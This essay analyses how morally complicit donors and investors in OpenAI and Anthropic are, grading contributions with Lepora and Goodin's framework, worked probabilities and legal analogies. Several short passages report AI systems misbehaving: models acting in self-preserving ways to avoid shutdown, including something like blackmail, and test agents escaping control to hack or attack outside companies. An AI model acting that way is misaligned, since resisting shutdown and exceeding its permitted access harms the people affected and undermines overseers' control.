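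Musk told the court that he was "a fool" who had given OpenAI free money to create a start-up. Even if he was right that the others misled him, this excuses him only for helping to create a commercial company, not for helping to create a lab that was trying to build something it had called potentially very damaging when he was its co-chair. The call notes weaken his excuse further, because by September 2017 he wanted to run the commercial version. But he had already made most of his donations by then, so the notes are better evidence of what he was willing to do than of what he expected in 2015.

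### The buyers of November 2026

The people who bought Anthropic's shares had far more evidence. About 94 pages of the 400-page prospectus dealt with risks, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account in Mint. Anthropic warned that AI could help people develop new bioweapons and could evolve beyond humans' ability to understand and control it. It said that models can behave in "self-preserving" ways to avoid being shut down, including something like blackmail, and that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be so large that no insurer would cover it.

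Buyers had some reason to discount this. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from being sued, so they include remote dangers along with likely ones. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted a mock warning about the end of civilisation for the lawyers to use. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary.

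The events of that summer were harder to dismiss as legal caution. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, another *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 agents, AI systems that act on their own, for weeks during a test. Some hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies after the company and a testing partner accidentally left them connected to the internet. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that the labs' work could destroy humanity, and a senior colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

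By November, then, no buyer could reasonably claim not to know that the risk was serious. Somebody buying ten shares would not be expected to read 400 pages, but the incidents were widely reported. The manager of a large fund should have read at least the company's safety policy. In it, Anthropic explained that it had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It had changed this because it thought pausing while less careful rivals carried on might leave the world less safe.

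The evidence was more mixed on whether buyers knew that Anthropic was doing wrong. Anthropic had disclosed its own failures, and its chief executive had promised to give outside safety evaluators early access to its systems. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who considered the danger a real investment risk, but saw it less as science fiction than as an operational problem that grows as models get more freedom. A buyer could have read all of this and honestly concluded that the safeguards were adequate. Some critics of the safety campaigners said that the warnings were overblown.

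But an honest opinion can still be careless. Someone who looked at the summer's events and decided that Anthropic was handling them well has a much better defence than someone who looked only at the revenue. On the knowledge part of the responsibility factor, the 2015 donors might score around 0.3 or 0.4 and the careless buyers around 0.8, with the careful buyers probably somewhere between. There is therefore a real gap between 2015 and 2026, but it is smaller than you would expect from the number of warnings, because both groups knew that the technology was dangerous and neither could be certain how the lab would behave.

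### Investors who come back

Lepora and Goodin also count how often somebody contributes. Amazon and Tallinn, for example, have each invested in Anthropic more than once.

Repeat payments matter because each is a chance to stop, and because the investor has usually learned something since the last one. The number of payments doesn't matter in itself, since Musk gave money to OpenAI every quarter and a donor who promised the same total in one cheque would be no less complicit. Tallinn's second investment came less than a year after his first, so he probably had little new evidence about how Anthropic behaved. Amazon had three years of such evidence by the time of its 2026 investment.

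Suppose that an investor puts the same amount into each of three rounds. Each time there is a 10% chance that the wrong would depend on her money, if it happened. When she first invests, a careful person would put the chance of the wrong at 5%. By the second round it is 10%, and by the third 25%. The chances that the lab endangers people because of her are then 0.5%, 1% and 2.5%, or about 4% altogether. (The true total is slightly lower, because adding them counts twice any case in which refusing either of two rounds would have prevented the wrong.)

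Critics who judged all three payments by what she knew at the end would get 7.5%, while she would get 1.5% if she judged them all by her innocence at the beginning. Her last payment accounts for more than half of the total, although she may think of it as merely keeping up a commitment she made years ago.

An existing backer may also be harder to replace than a newcomer offering the same sum. Other investors know that she has seen the lab from the inside, so they may take her refusal as a warning, but they would hardly notice a stranger's. She also has an incentive to invest again, because a failed round would reduce the value of the shares she already has. This puts pressure on her but doesn't force her to invest.

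An investor doesn't contribute again by keeping her old shares. She is responsible only for her original payment, unless she helps the lab in another way, such as by voting for a reckless plan or reassuring nervous investors.

### Is it hindsight?

Seed funders can object that critics examine OpenAI's donors only because OpenAI became enormous. Nobody remembers the many start-ups that came to nothing, and if OpenAI had run out of money in 2018, nobody would be asking what Hoffman should have known.

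This is a good objection to how critics usually choose whom to blame. Lepora and Goodin grade a contribution by what the contributor could expect, so critics who blame only the successful lab's donors are letting the outcome affect the grade. But the donors can still be graded, because OpenAI had described the danger in its announcement, before most of them had paid anything.

Hindsight can still distort estimates of what the donors could have foreseen, because we now know that OpenAI became commercial. Documents from the time are the best protection against this, but their evidence is mixed. The 2015 announcement makes the donors look worse, since they knew about the danger, while Sutskever's email makes them look better, since even an expert thought the key ideas were missing.

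Sutskever's email, the call notes and the diary extracts should be read with caution, though, because OpenAI published them in its dispute with Musk and had a motive to show that he wanted a company all along. It also accused him of quoting selectively from the same diary. The notes are better evidence about Musk than about other donors, who weren't on the call and had no reason to expect that their gifts would help to start a company.

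## Does the power to withdraw money lower the grade?

Elon Musk stopped his regular donations to OpenAI in 2017, but OpenAI kept the money he had already given and the researchers it had helped to hire. Many later funders of AI labs have had more ways out. They can sell their shares, and a few have had contracts that let them withhold money or reclaim it. But a funder who can leave at any time may not be less complicit than one who has committed herself for good.

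### What nobody can undo

Lepora and Goodin say in *On complicity and compromise* that an irreversible act might lock in a series of later acts that lead to the wrong. Such an act can strongly influence the wrong even if it happens long beforehand. Suppose a security guard publishes the plans of a bank vault online. He can delete the page at any time, but that makes no difference once the robbers have copied it.

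Whether the guard is free to delete the page is separate from whether anyone can undo what he did. Lepora (2017), in the précis of her book with Goodin, likewise grades how reversible "the contribution was" and doesn't mention how free the contributor is to leave. If two people each pay a lab $10 million for new shares, one may be free to sell hers the next morning while the other has agreed to hold his for ten years. The lab hires the same researchers and trains the same models with either payment, so the two contributions are equally irreversible.

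A gift that locks in later steps makes the wrong more likely. The donor who paid for a lab's first year was seven steps from the wrong, and if each step had a 70% chance of happening, her gift had about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of leading to it. Suppose her gift made two of those steps certain, because it secured the researchers and committed the lab to building much larger models. The chance would then be about 17% (0.7⁵), although she gave just as early. If the probability estimate already includes this increase, the gift's irreversibility shouldn't raise the grade again.

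Contracts for computing power are probably the clearest example of this in AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), only about a quarter of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments are subject to cancellation rights or unmet conditions. Anthropic must pay the rest even if its investors stop funding it, and the obvious way to earn the money is to sell more powerful models. An investor whose money helped Anthropic sign those contracts has therefore helped commit it to years of spending, whatever she later does with her shares.

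### Selling the stake

A funder who wants to leave has four main options. She can sell her stake, decline to join the next round, withhold money she has promised, or reclaim money she has paid. Selling takes no money from the lab, and declining only denies it new money. Withholding takes away money the lab was counting on, and reclaiming takes away money it already has.

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, is an extreme case of an investor selling its stake. It put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 and went bankrupt that November. In 2024 the administrators of its estate sold the whole stake in two parts, for a total of about $1.3 billion, to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. The buyers included an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. After the sales, FTX owned no shares and its founder was in prison. But the buyers paid the estate, and Anthropic still had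 whatever it had bought with the original $500 million.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Anthropic's public offering. Existing shareholders sold shares worth almost $2 billion, and Anthropic (2026) stated that it would receive none of the proceeds.

A buyer of shares doesn't take over the seller's part in the wrong, even though someone who buys a mortgaged house may take over the debt. The people who bought the estate's shares didn't give Anthropic $500 million in 2022, and they couldn't have prevented anything Anthropic did with it. If blame passed to the buyer with the shares, Bankman-Fried could have got rid of his by selling them.

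If enough investors sell, the lab may still have to pay slightly more to raise money later. A sale can also change who votes. Suppliers such as Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry no general vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated outsider. A supplier that sold its shares in protest would therefore give the buyer a vote it never had, though that vote would have little influence because the founders control 50.1% of the general vote.

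### Declining the next round

When an investor declines the next round, the lab keeps everything she has already given it. She stops adding to her contribution, which matters if she would have made the new payment knowing more than she did when she made the others, but the grade of her earlier payments does not change.

Amazon, for example, didn't buy shares in the private sale alongside Anthropic's offering. There is no sign that it meant this as a protest, and Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven other companies. Amazon's earlier investments stayed in the business and its data centres kept running Anthropic's models, so morally it had hardly withdrawn.

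Musk's decision to stop giving had more effect, because it left OpenAI short of money. OpenAI had other reasons for becoming commercial, but losing its biggest donor probably made investors such as Microsoft more attractive. A funder who leaves a lab short of money can't assume it will do less. It may replace her with someone who cares less about safety, and she should allow for that when deciding whether to withdraw.

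### Withholding money already promised

A promise of money can contribute to a wrong before anybody pays. A lab can rely on a promised $20 billion to sign leases and hire staff. If the investor then refuses to pay, the lab has a budget shortfall, so the investor's refusal is more powerful than declining a funding round it had never promised to join.

But investors can usually withhold promised money only on agreed terms. Before the November offering, Google had yet to provide up to $20 billion in conditional funding to Anthropic, and AMD had yet to provide up to $5 billion, tied to the installation of its chips. If Anthropic met the conditions, Google and AMD owed the money whether or not they approved of what it was doing.

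In November, Google and AMD paid part of their commitments early. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, Google was to buy $10 billion of shares and AMD $2.5 billion, together almost half of the $26 billion private sale. Zinner explains that each purchase reduced the company's remaining commitment by the same amount, leaving up to $10 billion for Google and up to $2.5 billion for AMD. Anthropic no longer had to meet any conditions to get the $12.5 billion. In its own filing, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, Anthropic described Google as funding part of its "previously committed investment obligations".

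AMD paid especially early. It expected Anthropic to start installing the first gigawatt of AMD's chips in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). AMD had therefore paid half of its maximum before the installation that was supposed to release the money had begun, so it will not be able to withhold that half when Anthropic reaches the first milestones.

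Only part of the $12.5 billion counts as a new contribution, because paying it early made a possible payment certain without raising the most that Google and AMD could end up paying. If there was an 80% chance that Anthropic would have met the conditions, the promises were worth $10 billion on average, and paying early raised the contribution by a quarter. If the chance was 50%, paying early doubled it. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in its contract with Google, as Rijo reports. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that Google's money was probably more likely than not to come anyway.

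These averages may still understate the change. Google and AMD could have kept their money if Anthropic's revenue had fallen short or its chips had arrived late, which is when Anthropic would have needed it most. A struggling lab can find it hard to replace $12.5 billion, while a successful one can raise it elsewhere, so each dollar given up front is likely to be more central than a dollar paid only after success.

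But the conditions gave Google and AMD little power over safety. A lab that releases a dangerous model meets its revenue targets sooner if the model sells well. Broadcom's loan is similar. Rijo reports that its notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", so on those terms a breach makes the money more expensive without necessarily stopping it. By paying early, Google and AMD gave up the power to withhold money from a failing customer, but they never had the power to withhold it because a customer was reckless. Paying early therefore adds less to their grade than the size of the sums suggests.

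### Reclaiming money already paid

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its corporate form within two years. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, about a year before the deadline, so the investors had no reason to use this right.

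If the investors had been able to use their power to withdraw, OpenAI would have had to find $6.6 billion from its other cash or from new investors, even though it had already spent their money. But they couldn't have taken back the models OpenAI had trained in the meantime, or what its researchers had learned by training them. Reclaiming money a year or two later mostly limits the models a lab can train afterwards. It also works only if the lab can repay the money, and it has the least effect on labs that can easily do so.

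The grounds on which investors may reclaim their money also matter. Investors could have used the 2024 right if OpenAI had stayed as it was, but the right ended once OpenAI became the kind of company they wanted. It did not let them withdraw on the ground that OpenAI was endangering people. An investor who regretted the payment in 2026, after OpenAI lost control of its test agents, could not have used it.

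The right to reclaim the money may even have made things slightly worse. Suppose the change of form raised OpenAI's chance of endangering people from 25% to 30%, and the prospect of having to repay $6.6 billion raised the chance of the change from 60% to 90%. The overall chance of endangering people would then have risen from 28% to 29.5%. Some people would dispute that the change of form raised the danger, because the charity still controls the company. But if it did, the investors contributed to the danger through their right to reclaim the money as well as through the money itself.

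### An unused power as a discount

Suppose, though, that an investor could reclaim her money for any reason, and that doing so would undo its effects. She might argue that her contribution was smaller from the start, because there was a good chance that she would take the money back before it did any harm. If q is the chance that she would withdraw in time, then:

Remaining contribution = (1 − q) × original contribution

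Suppose there is a 2% chance that the lab will endanger people because of her money if she never withdraws it. If q is 0.5, the chance falls to 1%, which halves her contribution. If q is 0.05, it falls only to 1.9%.

This fits Lepora and Goodin's view that we should judge an act by what the agent could expect when she acted. They count other people's later choices as reasons why a wrong might not follow from a contribution, and it would be odd to ignore her own later choices. Estimating q is difficult. To withdraw in time, she must notice the danger early enough, have a contract that lets her leave, and be willing to leave. Even if each of these had an 80% chance, q would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). If she has a 50% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of having the right terms and a 20% chance of being willing, q is 0.05. The second estimate looks more realistic for most investors, because labs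 know more about their models than investors do and few contracts allow investors to leave over safety.

She also has to estimate q for the cases in which the lab endangers people. An investor may be quite likely to withdraw in general, because labs often disappoint their backers commercially. But a lab is usually most dangerous when it has just built something powerful, and its shares are then likely to be rising. Suppose she would withdraw in 40 of 100 possible futures, nearly all of them ones in which the lab is failing. The lab endangers people in ten of the 100, and she would withdraw in only one of those ten. The correct q is 0.1, and using 0.4 would give her credit for withdrawing in futures where the lab endangers no one.

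An investor's power to sell her shares doesn't lower her grade. It affects her own risk but has almost no bearing on her complicity. Even if FTX had been certain in 2022 that it would sell its Anthropic shares within two years, its expected contribution would have been the same, because Anthropic would still have had the $500 million after the sale.

### Leaving the money where it is

The opposite view is that a power to withdraw can make an investor who doesn't use it more complicit. Suppose a woman lends a friend her van and then learns that he plans to rob a bank with it. She could ask for it back. If she doesn't, she is still helping him, and now she knows about the robbery.

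An investor who can take her money back from the lab is in much the same position as the woman with the van. If merely condoning a wrong can help sustain later ones, leaving money with a lab she knows to be reckless seems to contribute at least as strongly. An investor who merely keeps her old shares isn't in this position, since she can't get her money back from the lab.

An investor who doesn't take her money back has failed to remove her own help. Some people will object that this is only an omission, and that we usually blame people less for failing to prevent a harm than for contributing to it. That is a reasonable point about bystanders, who fail to stop somebody else's crime, but the investor had already contributed to the harm.

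Blaming her once for paying the money and again for leaving the same money in place would be double counting. One way to avoid this is to divide the contribution into the part she could no longer withdraw when she learned of the danger and the part she still could. The first part is judged by what she knew when she paid, and the second by what she knew when she decided to leave it there.

Suppose the badness of the wrong is 100 and a funder's contribution to it is 0.05. Her responsibility was 0.4 when she paid, because she had little evidence of how the lab would behave, and 0.8 once the danger was obvious. If she could not get the money back, her blame would be 0.4 × 100 × 0.05 = 2. Now suppose she could reclaim it, but half of its effect could no longer be undone by the time she saw the danger. If she leaves the money there, her blame is (0.4 × 100 × 0.025) + (0.8 × 100 × 0.025) = 3. If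 she takes it back, her blame is 0.4 × 100 × 0.025 = 1.

The power to withdraw therefore lowers her blame if she uses it and raises it if she doesn't. Its average effect depends on q, the chance that she would take the money back once she saw the danger. Her expected blame is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3. At q = 0.5 that is 2, the same as without the power. At q = 0.05 it is 2.9. In this example the power lowers expected blame only for someone who is more likely than not to use it.

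The break-even point depends on how much she learned after paying. The power to withdraw lowers expected blame only if 1 − q is less than her early responsibility divided by her later responsibility. A late-stage investor who was already well informed when she paid, and whose responsibility rose from 0.7 to 0.8, breaks even at a q of 0.125. Seed funders usually learn far more after they pay, so an unused power to withdraw would count more heavily against them, but few of them have one.

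This way of counting seems to reward funders for giving up control, because a funder who can't get her money back avoids the higher figure. But if she could easily have negotiated a right to reclaim it, and a careful person would have done so, she can't use the lack of that right as an excuse. The calculation also covers only blame. The public is better off with funders who can withdraw and do so than with funders who can't, even if some who could have withdrawn deserve more blame for staying.

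### The accomplice who backs out

Section 2.06(6)(c) of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their own laws, sets out how an accomplice can stop being one. A person is not an accomplice if he ends his complicity before the crime and either makes his help "wholly" ineffective, or gives the police timely warning or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the crime.

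Walking away does not end complicity if the help already given still has an effect. In the 1975 English case *R v Becerra*, Becerra broke into a house with another man and gave him a knife to use if anyone interrupted them. When a tenant came downstairs, Becerra said they should go and climbed out of a window, and the other man stabbed the tenant to death. The Court of Appeal upheld Becerra's conviction for murder, because by then he would have had to do something "vastly more effective" than leave. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* similarly concludes that a man who helps to plan a heist and then backs out is not a co-principal in the robbery but is still a contributor to it.

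An investor who only sells her shares ends her own connection with the lab, but the lab keeps the money. Declining the next funding round avoids a new contribution, but it is no better as a way of withdrawing from what the earlier money funds.

Reclaiming the money comes closer to what the Code requires but seldom meets the requirement. An accomplice who lent a gun can take it back, and if the robbers got no other use out of it, he has removed his help. But an investor who gets her $10 million back a year later can't undo the research it paid for. Withholding a promised payment before the lab has relied on it may be the only financial step that wholly removes the help.

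The Code's other route is therefore more useful to most investors, because it doesn't depend on getting money back. Someone who learns that a lab is about to release a dangerous model can warn the government, tell other investors or try to change the lab's decision, whether or not she still owns the shares. MSF's French section did something like this when it left the Rwandan camps and publicly explained why. A confidentiality agreement is a weak excuse for silence if the danger is as serious as the assumed wrong implies.

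The Code determines whether a person is an accomplice at all, while Lepora and Goodin grade how complicit she was, so their results can differ. If an investor's warning stops a release, the Code would treat her as if she had never been an accomplice to it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, her payment keeps its original grade, because nothing she did later changes what she could have expected when she made it. The difference is easier to accept given that lawmakers also want to give accomplices a reason to back out. This may also be why the clause doesn't mention motive, so an investor who warned the authorities only because she was afraid of being sued would still qualify.

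## Does setting conditions on money lower the grade?

An investor who will never get her money back may still be able to change what a lab does. She can ask for a seat on the board, make part of the payment depend on a promise, or call the chief executive. This leverage improves her grade only if she uses it to make the lab safer.

### A grant with a board seat

Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, bought influence more openly than any other early funder. According to its *OpenAI general support* (2017), the foundation gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

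OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and the foundation proposed the partnership instead. The foundation thought the money alone would probably do some good, but said the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

The foundation had modest leverage. Its $30 million was up to a third of what OpenAI received from donors other than Musk, but it planned only informal reviews each year and a thorough one when it considered renewing the grant. So for three years Karnofsky could persuade people and cast one vote, and the foundation's main financial threat was that it might not give again.

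It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Somebody who had gone through the old correspondence and talked to him wrote on the EA Forum that he kept safety and governance on the board's agenda, but that one director's influence is difficult to prove. Another participant had heard that his seat led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret. Neither could name a decision he had changed.

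The first writer also thought OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, but would have had to raise money and set up its for-profit arm sooner. A critic replied that $30 million pays for a lot of experiments, and that one impressive result might have persuaded Microsoft to invest.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly got the foundation's approval in exchange for the board seat. (He is a blogger, not the Reid Hoffman who funded OpenAI.) By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. A young researcher could reasonably have concluded that people who worried about AI wanted her to work at OpenAI.

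A board seat also makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because a director can ask questions that an ordinary donor can't. The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made it easier for the foundation to persuade OpenAI in private but harder to criticise it in public.

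The board seat probably made OpenAI a little safer, but it also increased the foundation's responsibility for what OpenAI did next. Which effect matters more depends mostly on what Karnofsky said in meetings that nobody has described.

### November 2023

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

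OpenAI's investors had no formal power to reverse Sam Altman's firing. The charity's board controlled the company, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and employees had reason to fear that the sale would collapse without Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

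Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

Secondary purchases don't fund a lab, but in this case the prospect of one gave investors leverage over its staff. The staff also had their own reasons to want Altman back, so they might have forced his return without investors' help. But Microsoft's offer made their threat to quit much more credible, because they could all leave on Monday and still have jobs.

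The investors used their leverage, but it is less clear whether they used it for or against safety. They wanted Altman back as chief executive, and there is little sign that they were trying to change safety policy. OpenAI later said an outside law firm had found that the directors did not fire him out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

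Even if the law firm was right, the outcome probably made the public less safe. The board was the only body inside OpenAI that could overrule its managers, and later directors could see what had happened to the last ones who tried. An investor who helped bring Altman back may have weakened that safeguard without having any opinion about safety.

### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and expected other investors to provide $10 billion of that. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

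SoftBank never had to reduce its investment, but the condition still gave OpenAI a strong reason to meet the deadline, because it stood to lose $20 billion. OpenAI already wanted to restructure, and earlier investors had given it until the autumn of 2026. SoftBank's condition brought that date forward by about nine months.

The safety conditions came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, rather than from investors. In return for not opposing the restructuring, they obtained several commitments from OpenAI, including that directors deciding questions of safety and security would consider only its mission and not its shareholders' profits.

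SoftBank made $20 billion depend on OpenAI's legal form, so it could have made some of that money depend on an outside safety test. OpenAI might have refused and looked for the money elsewhere, but there is no sign that SoftBank asked. SoftBank had a great deal of leverage and used it for commercial ends.

### From plan-taker to plan-maker

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin distinguish plan-makers, who help draw up the plan for a wrong, from plan-takers, who follow a plan others made. They imagine two scientists working on a nuclear bomb. One helps make the plan, while the other does technical work to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Both are complicit, but the first has the larger planning role, which raises the contribution factor.

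Most investors resemble the second scientist. Lepora and Goodin compare grudging plan-takers to price-takers, who may resent a price but pay it anyway. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 accepted both the price and the plan as given.

An investor who sets conditions helps decide what the lab does, instead of only funding its plan. On a simple reading of the scheme, this worsens her grade even if the conditions make the lab safer.

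Lepora and Goodin define plan-makers as people who help to formulate the plan for the wrong in question. The wrong assumed here is imposing serious risk without adequate safeguards. An investor who insists on good safety tests helps to plan the lab's work, but not that wrong. An investor who insists that the lab release a model before its tests are finished does help to plan the wrong, because the haste is part of what makes the release wrong.

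A condition that secures only a weak safeguard is hard to grade. Suppose a model needs three months of testing, the lab would have done none, and an investor bargains for two weeks. The lab then releases a dangerous model on a schedule she helped to write. It would be odd to grade her worse than an investor who asked for nothing. It is sensible to compare her condition with what the lab would otherwise have done, and to count her as a plan-maker only for the parts that made things worse. She deserves less credit if she accepted two weeks when she could have got three months, and less still if she then told everyone the model was safe.

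A numerical example helps show how much the direction of a condition matters. Suppose a fund is considering investing in a lab that has a 25% chance of endangering people. If the fund declines, there is a 90% chance that another fund would invest without conditions.

- If the fund invests without conditions, there is a 2.5% chance that the lab endangers people because of its money (0.1 × 25%).
- If it insists on tests that cut the danger to 15%, the chance is 1.5%.
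- If it insists on something that raises the danger to 30%, the chance is 7.5%. The lab endangers people in 30% of futures with the fund's money and in 22.5% without it (0.9 × 25%).

A condition that adds five points of danger therefore triples the fund's contribution, while one that removes ten points reduces it by less than half, because other people would have funded most of the removed danger anyway. The public still benefits, since the danger is 15% instead of the 22.5% it would have been without the fund. In Lepora and Goodin's scheme, that benefit belongs in the final weighing of good against harm, and may well justify the investment.

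Anyone who still counts the safety condition as plan-making has to specify how much that role increases the fund's contribution, and Lepora and Goodin give no number. In this example, the condition would still lower the fund's contribution unless the planning role multiplied the 1.5% by more than about 1.67.

### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In early 2026 investors had a chance to defend a lab's safeguards. Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the US Defense Department was pressing four AI labs to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal.

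On 27 February President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and said that every government contractor would then have to stop using its technology. Anthropic disputed that he had the power to require this. Its contract with the Defense Department was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of its annual revenue, but it sold mostly to businesses, many of which also sold to the government.

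The dispute came at a bad time for investors who wanted to put financial pressure on either side. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in February, so they could hardly threaten to withhold money they had just paid.

Anthropic's investors could still talk to the company and to officials. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, while the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq talked to Anthropic's executives and other investors about possible solutions. Some investors also contacted people they knew in the administration. They told Anthropic that they supported it and wanted it to find a settlement. Some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials,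 and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some also accepted that he couldn't be seen to give in without alienating staff and customers.

The investors did not agree on what they wanted. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help the company, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Mathews expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

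Whether the investors' pressure was good or bad for safety depends on the settlement they wanted. Getting Anthropic to drop its ban on autonomous weapons would have removed a safeguard, while getting officials to withdraw their threat would have protected one. Those who lobbied the administration may plausibly have wanted the latter. A settlement also didn't have to mean giving in, since OpenAI had just signed a deal that, according to Altman, prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reuters reported no threat to withhold money and no demand that Anthropic abandon its limits, and Anthropic was still refusing to abandon them in the first days of March.

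If the investors had any influence, then, it was probably on Anthropic's tone. That is too little to change anyone's grade much.

### Does a stake buy silence?

The dispute also tests the common suspicion that a stake in a lab does more to keep safety-minded investors quiet than to give them influence. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Hegseth and Jassy had discussed Anthropic at a recent meeting and that Jassy declined to take its side. Other prominent backers said nothing in public. One investor feared worsening relations with the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet.

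Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, but the US government was also an important customer, so Amazon had a good deal to lose by speaking. An industry group that included Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI did send a letter expressing concern, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

This supports the suspicion less than it seems to. The worry is that owning shares stops safety-minded investors from criticising a lab's recklessness. But Jassy declined to defend a lab's caution, and he had reason to be careful around the Pentagon whether or not he owned any of Anthropic. Several small investors gave their opinions under their own names, and some were hostile to Anthropic's position.

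The suspicion fits the early funders better. In the debate over Anthropic's first funding round, one critic thought that companies exclude investors who criticize them from later rounds. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's grant announcement before publication. If Open Philanthropy's board seat brought good changes, confidentiality agreements have kept them from the public.

An investor who says nothing in public can still have influence. Directors and large investors often get their way because they complain in private, and a director who attacked the company in the newspapers would soon lose her colleagues' trust. But outsiders can't tell an investor who quietly achieved a great deal from one who achieved nothing. Since almost any investor can claim to be working behind the scenes, it is reasonable to give her little credit for it unless she can name something that changed.

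### What Anthropic's shareholders can still ask for

Anthropic's public offering left its shareholders with very little formal power. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the sale and Google 13.4%, slightly less once the banks had sold extra shares. Those holdings are all non-voting Class N stock. Class A shares do have votes, but the seven founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote, so they would win even if every other shareholder voted against them.

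That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent its public mission, elects the other four. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. So no outside investor, however large, can put a director on the board without the consent of the founders or the trust.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will do much for safety. On his reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He expects it to run the company only once enough founders have left. Zinner gives more weight to the trust's power to choose a majority of the board. Both could be right, because the power to choose directors matters less if others can overrule the trustees.

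An investor who wants to impose a condition now has to do it another way, such as through a supply contract. Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw their money, which deliveries release a payment, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. None of the terms made public so far concerns safety. A company that rents several gigawatts of computing power to Anthropic could in principle ask for a safety term, and Anthropic would find that company harder to replace than any shareholder.

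Funders could also set conditions when Anthropic next raises money. Anthropic will need much more money to meet its commitments, and a group of large funds could agree to invest only if the company accepted independent safety checks. One fund acting alone would probably lose its place to another investor. Delaware law also lets holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public interest, though it gives the directors wide discretion.

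Ordinary buyers therefore shouldn't get worse grades for failing to use leverage they don't have. But they can't claim they bought shares to make Anthropic safer, because they could read in the prospectus how few votes they were getting.

### Who asked for the delay?

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety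 and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

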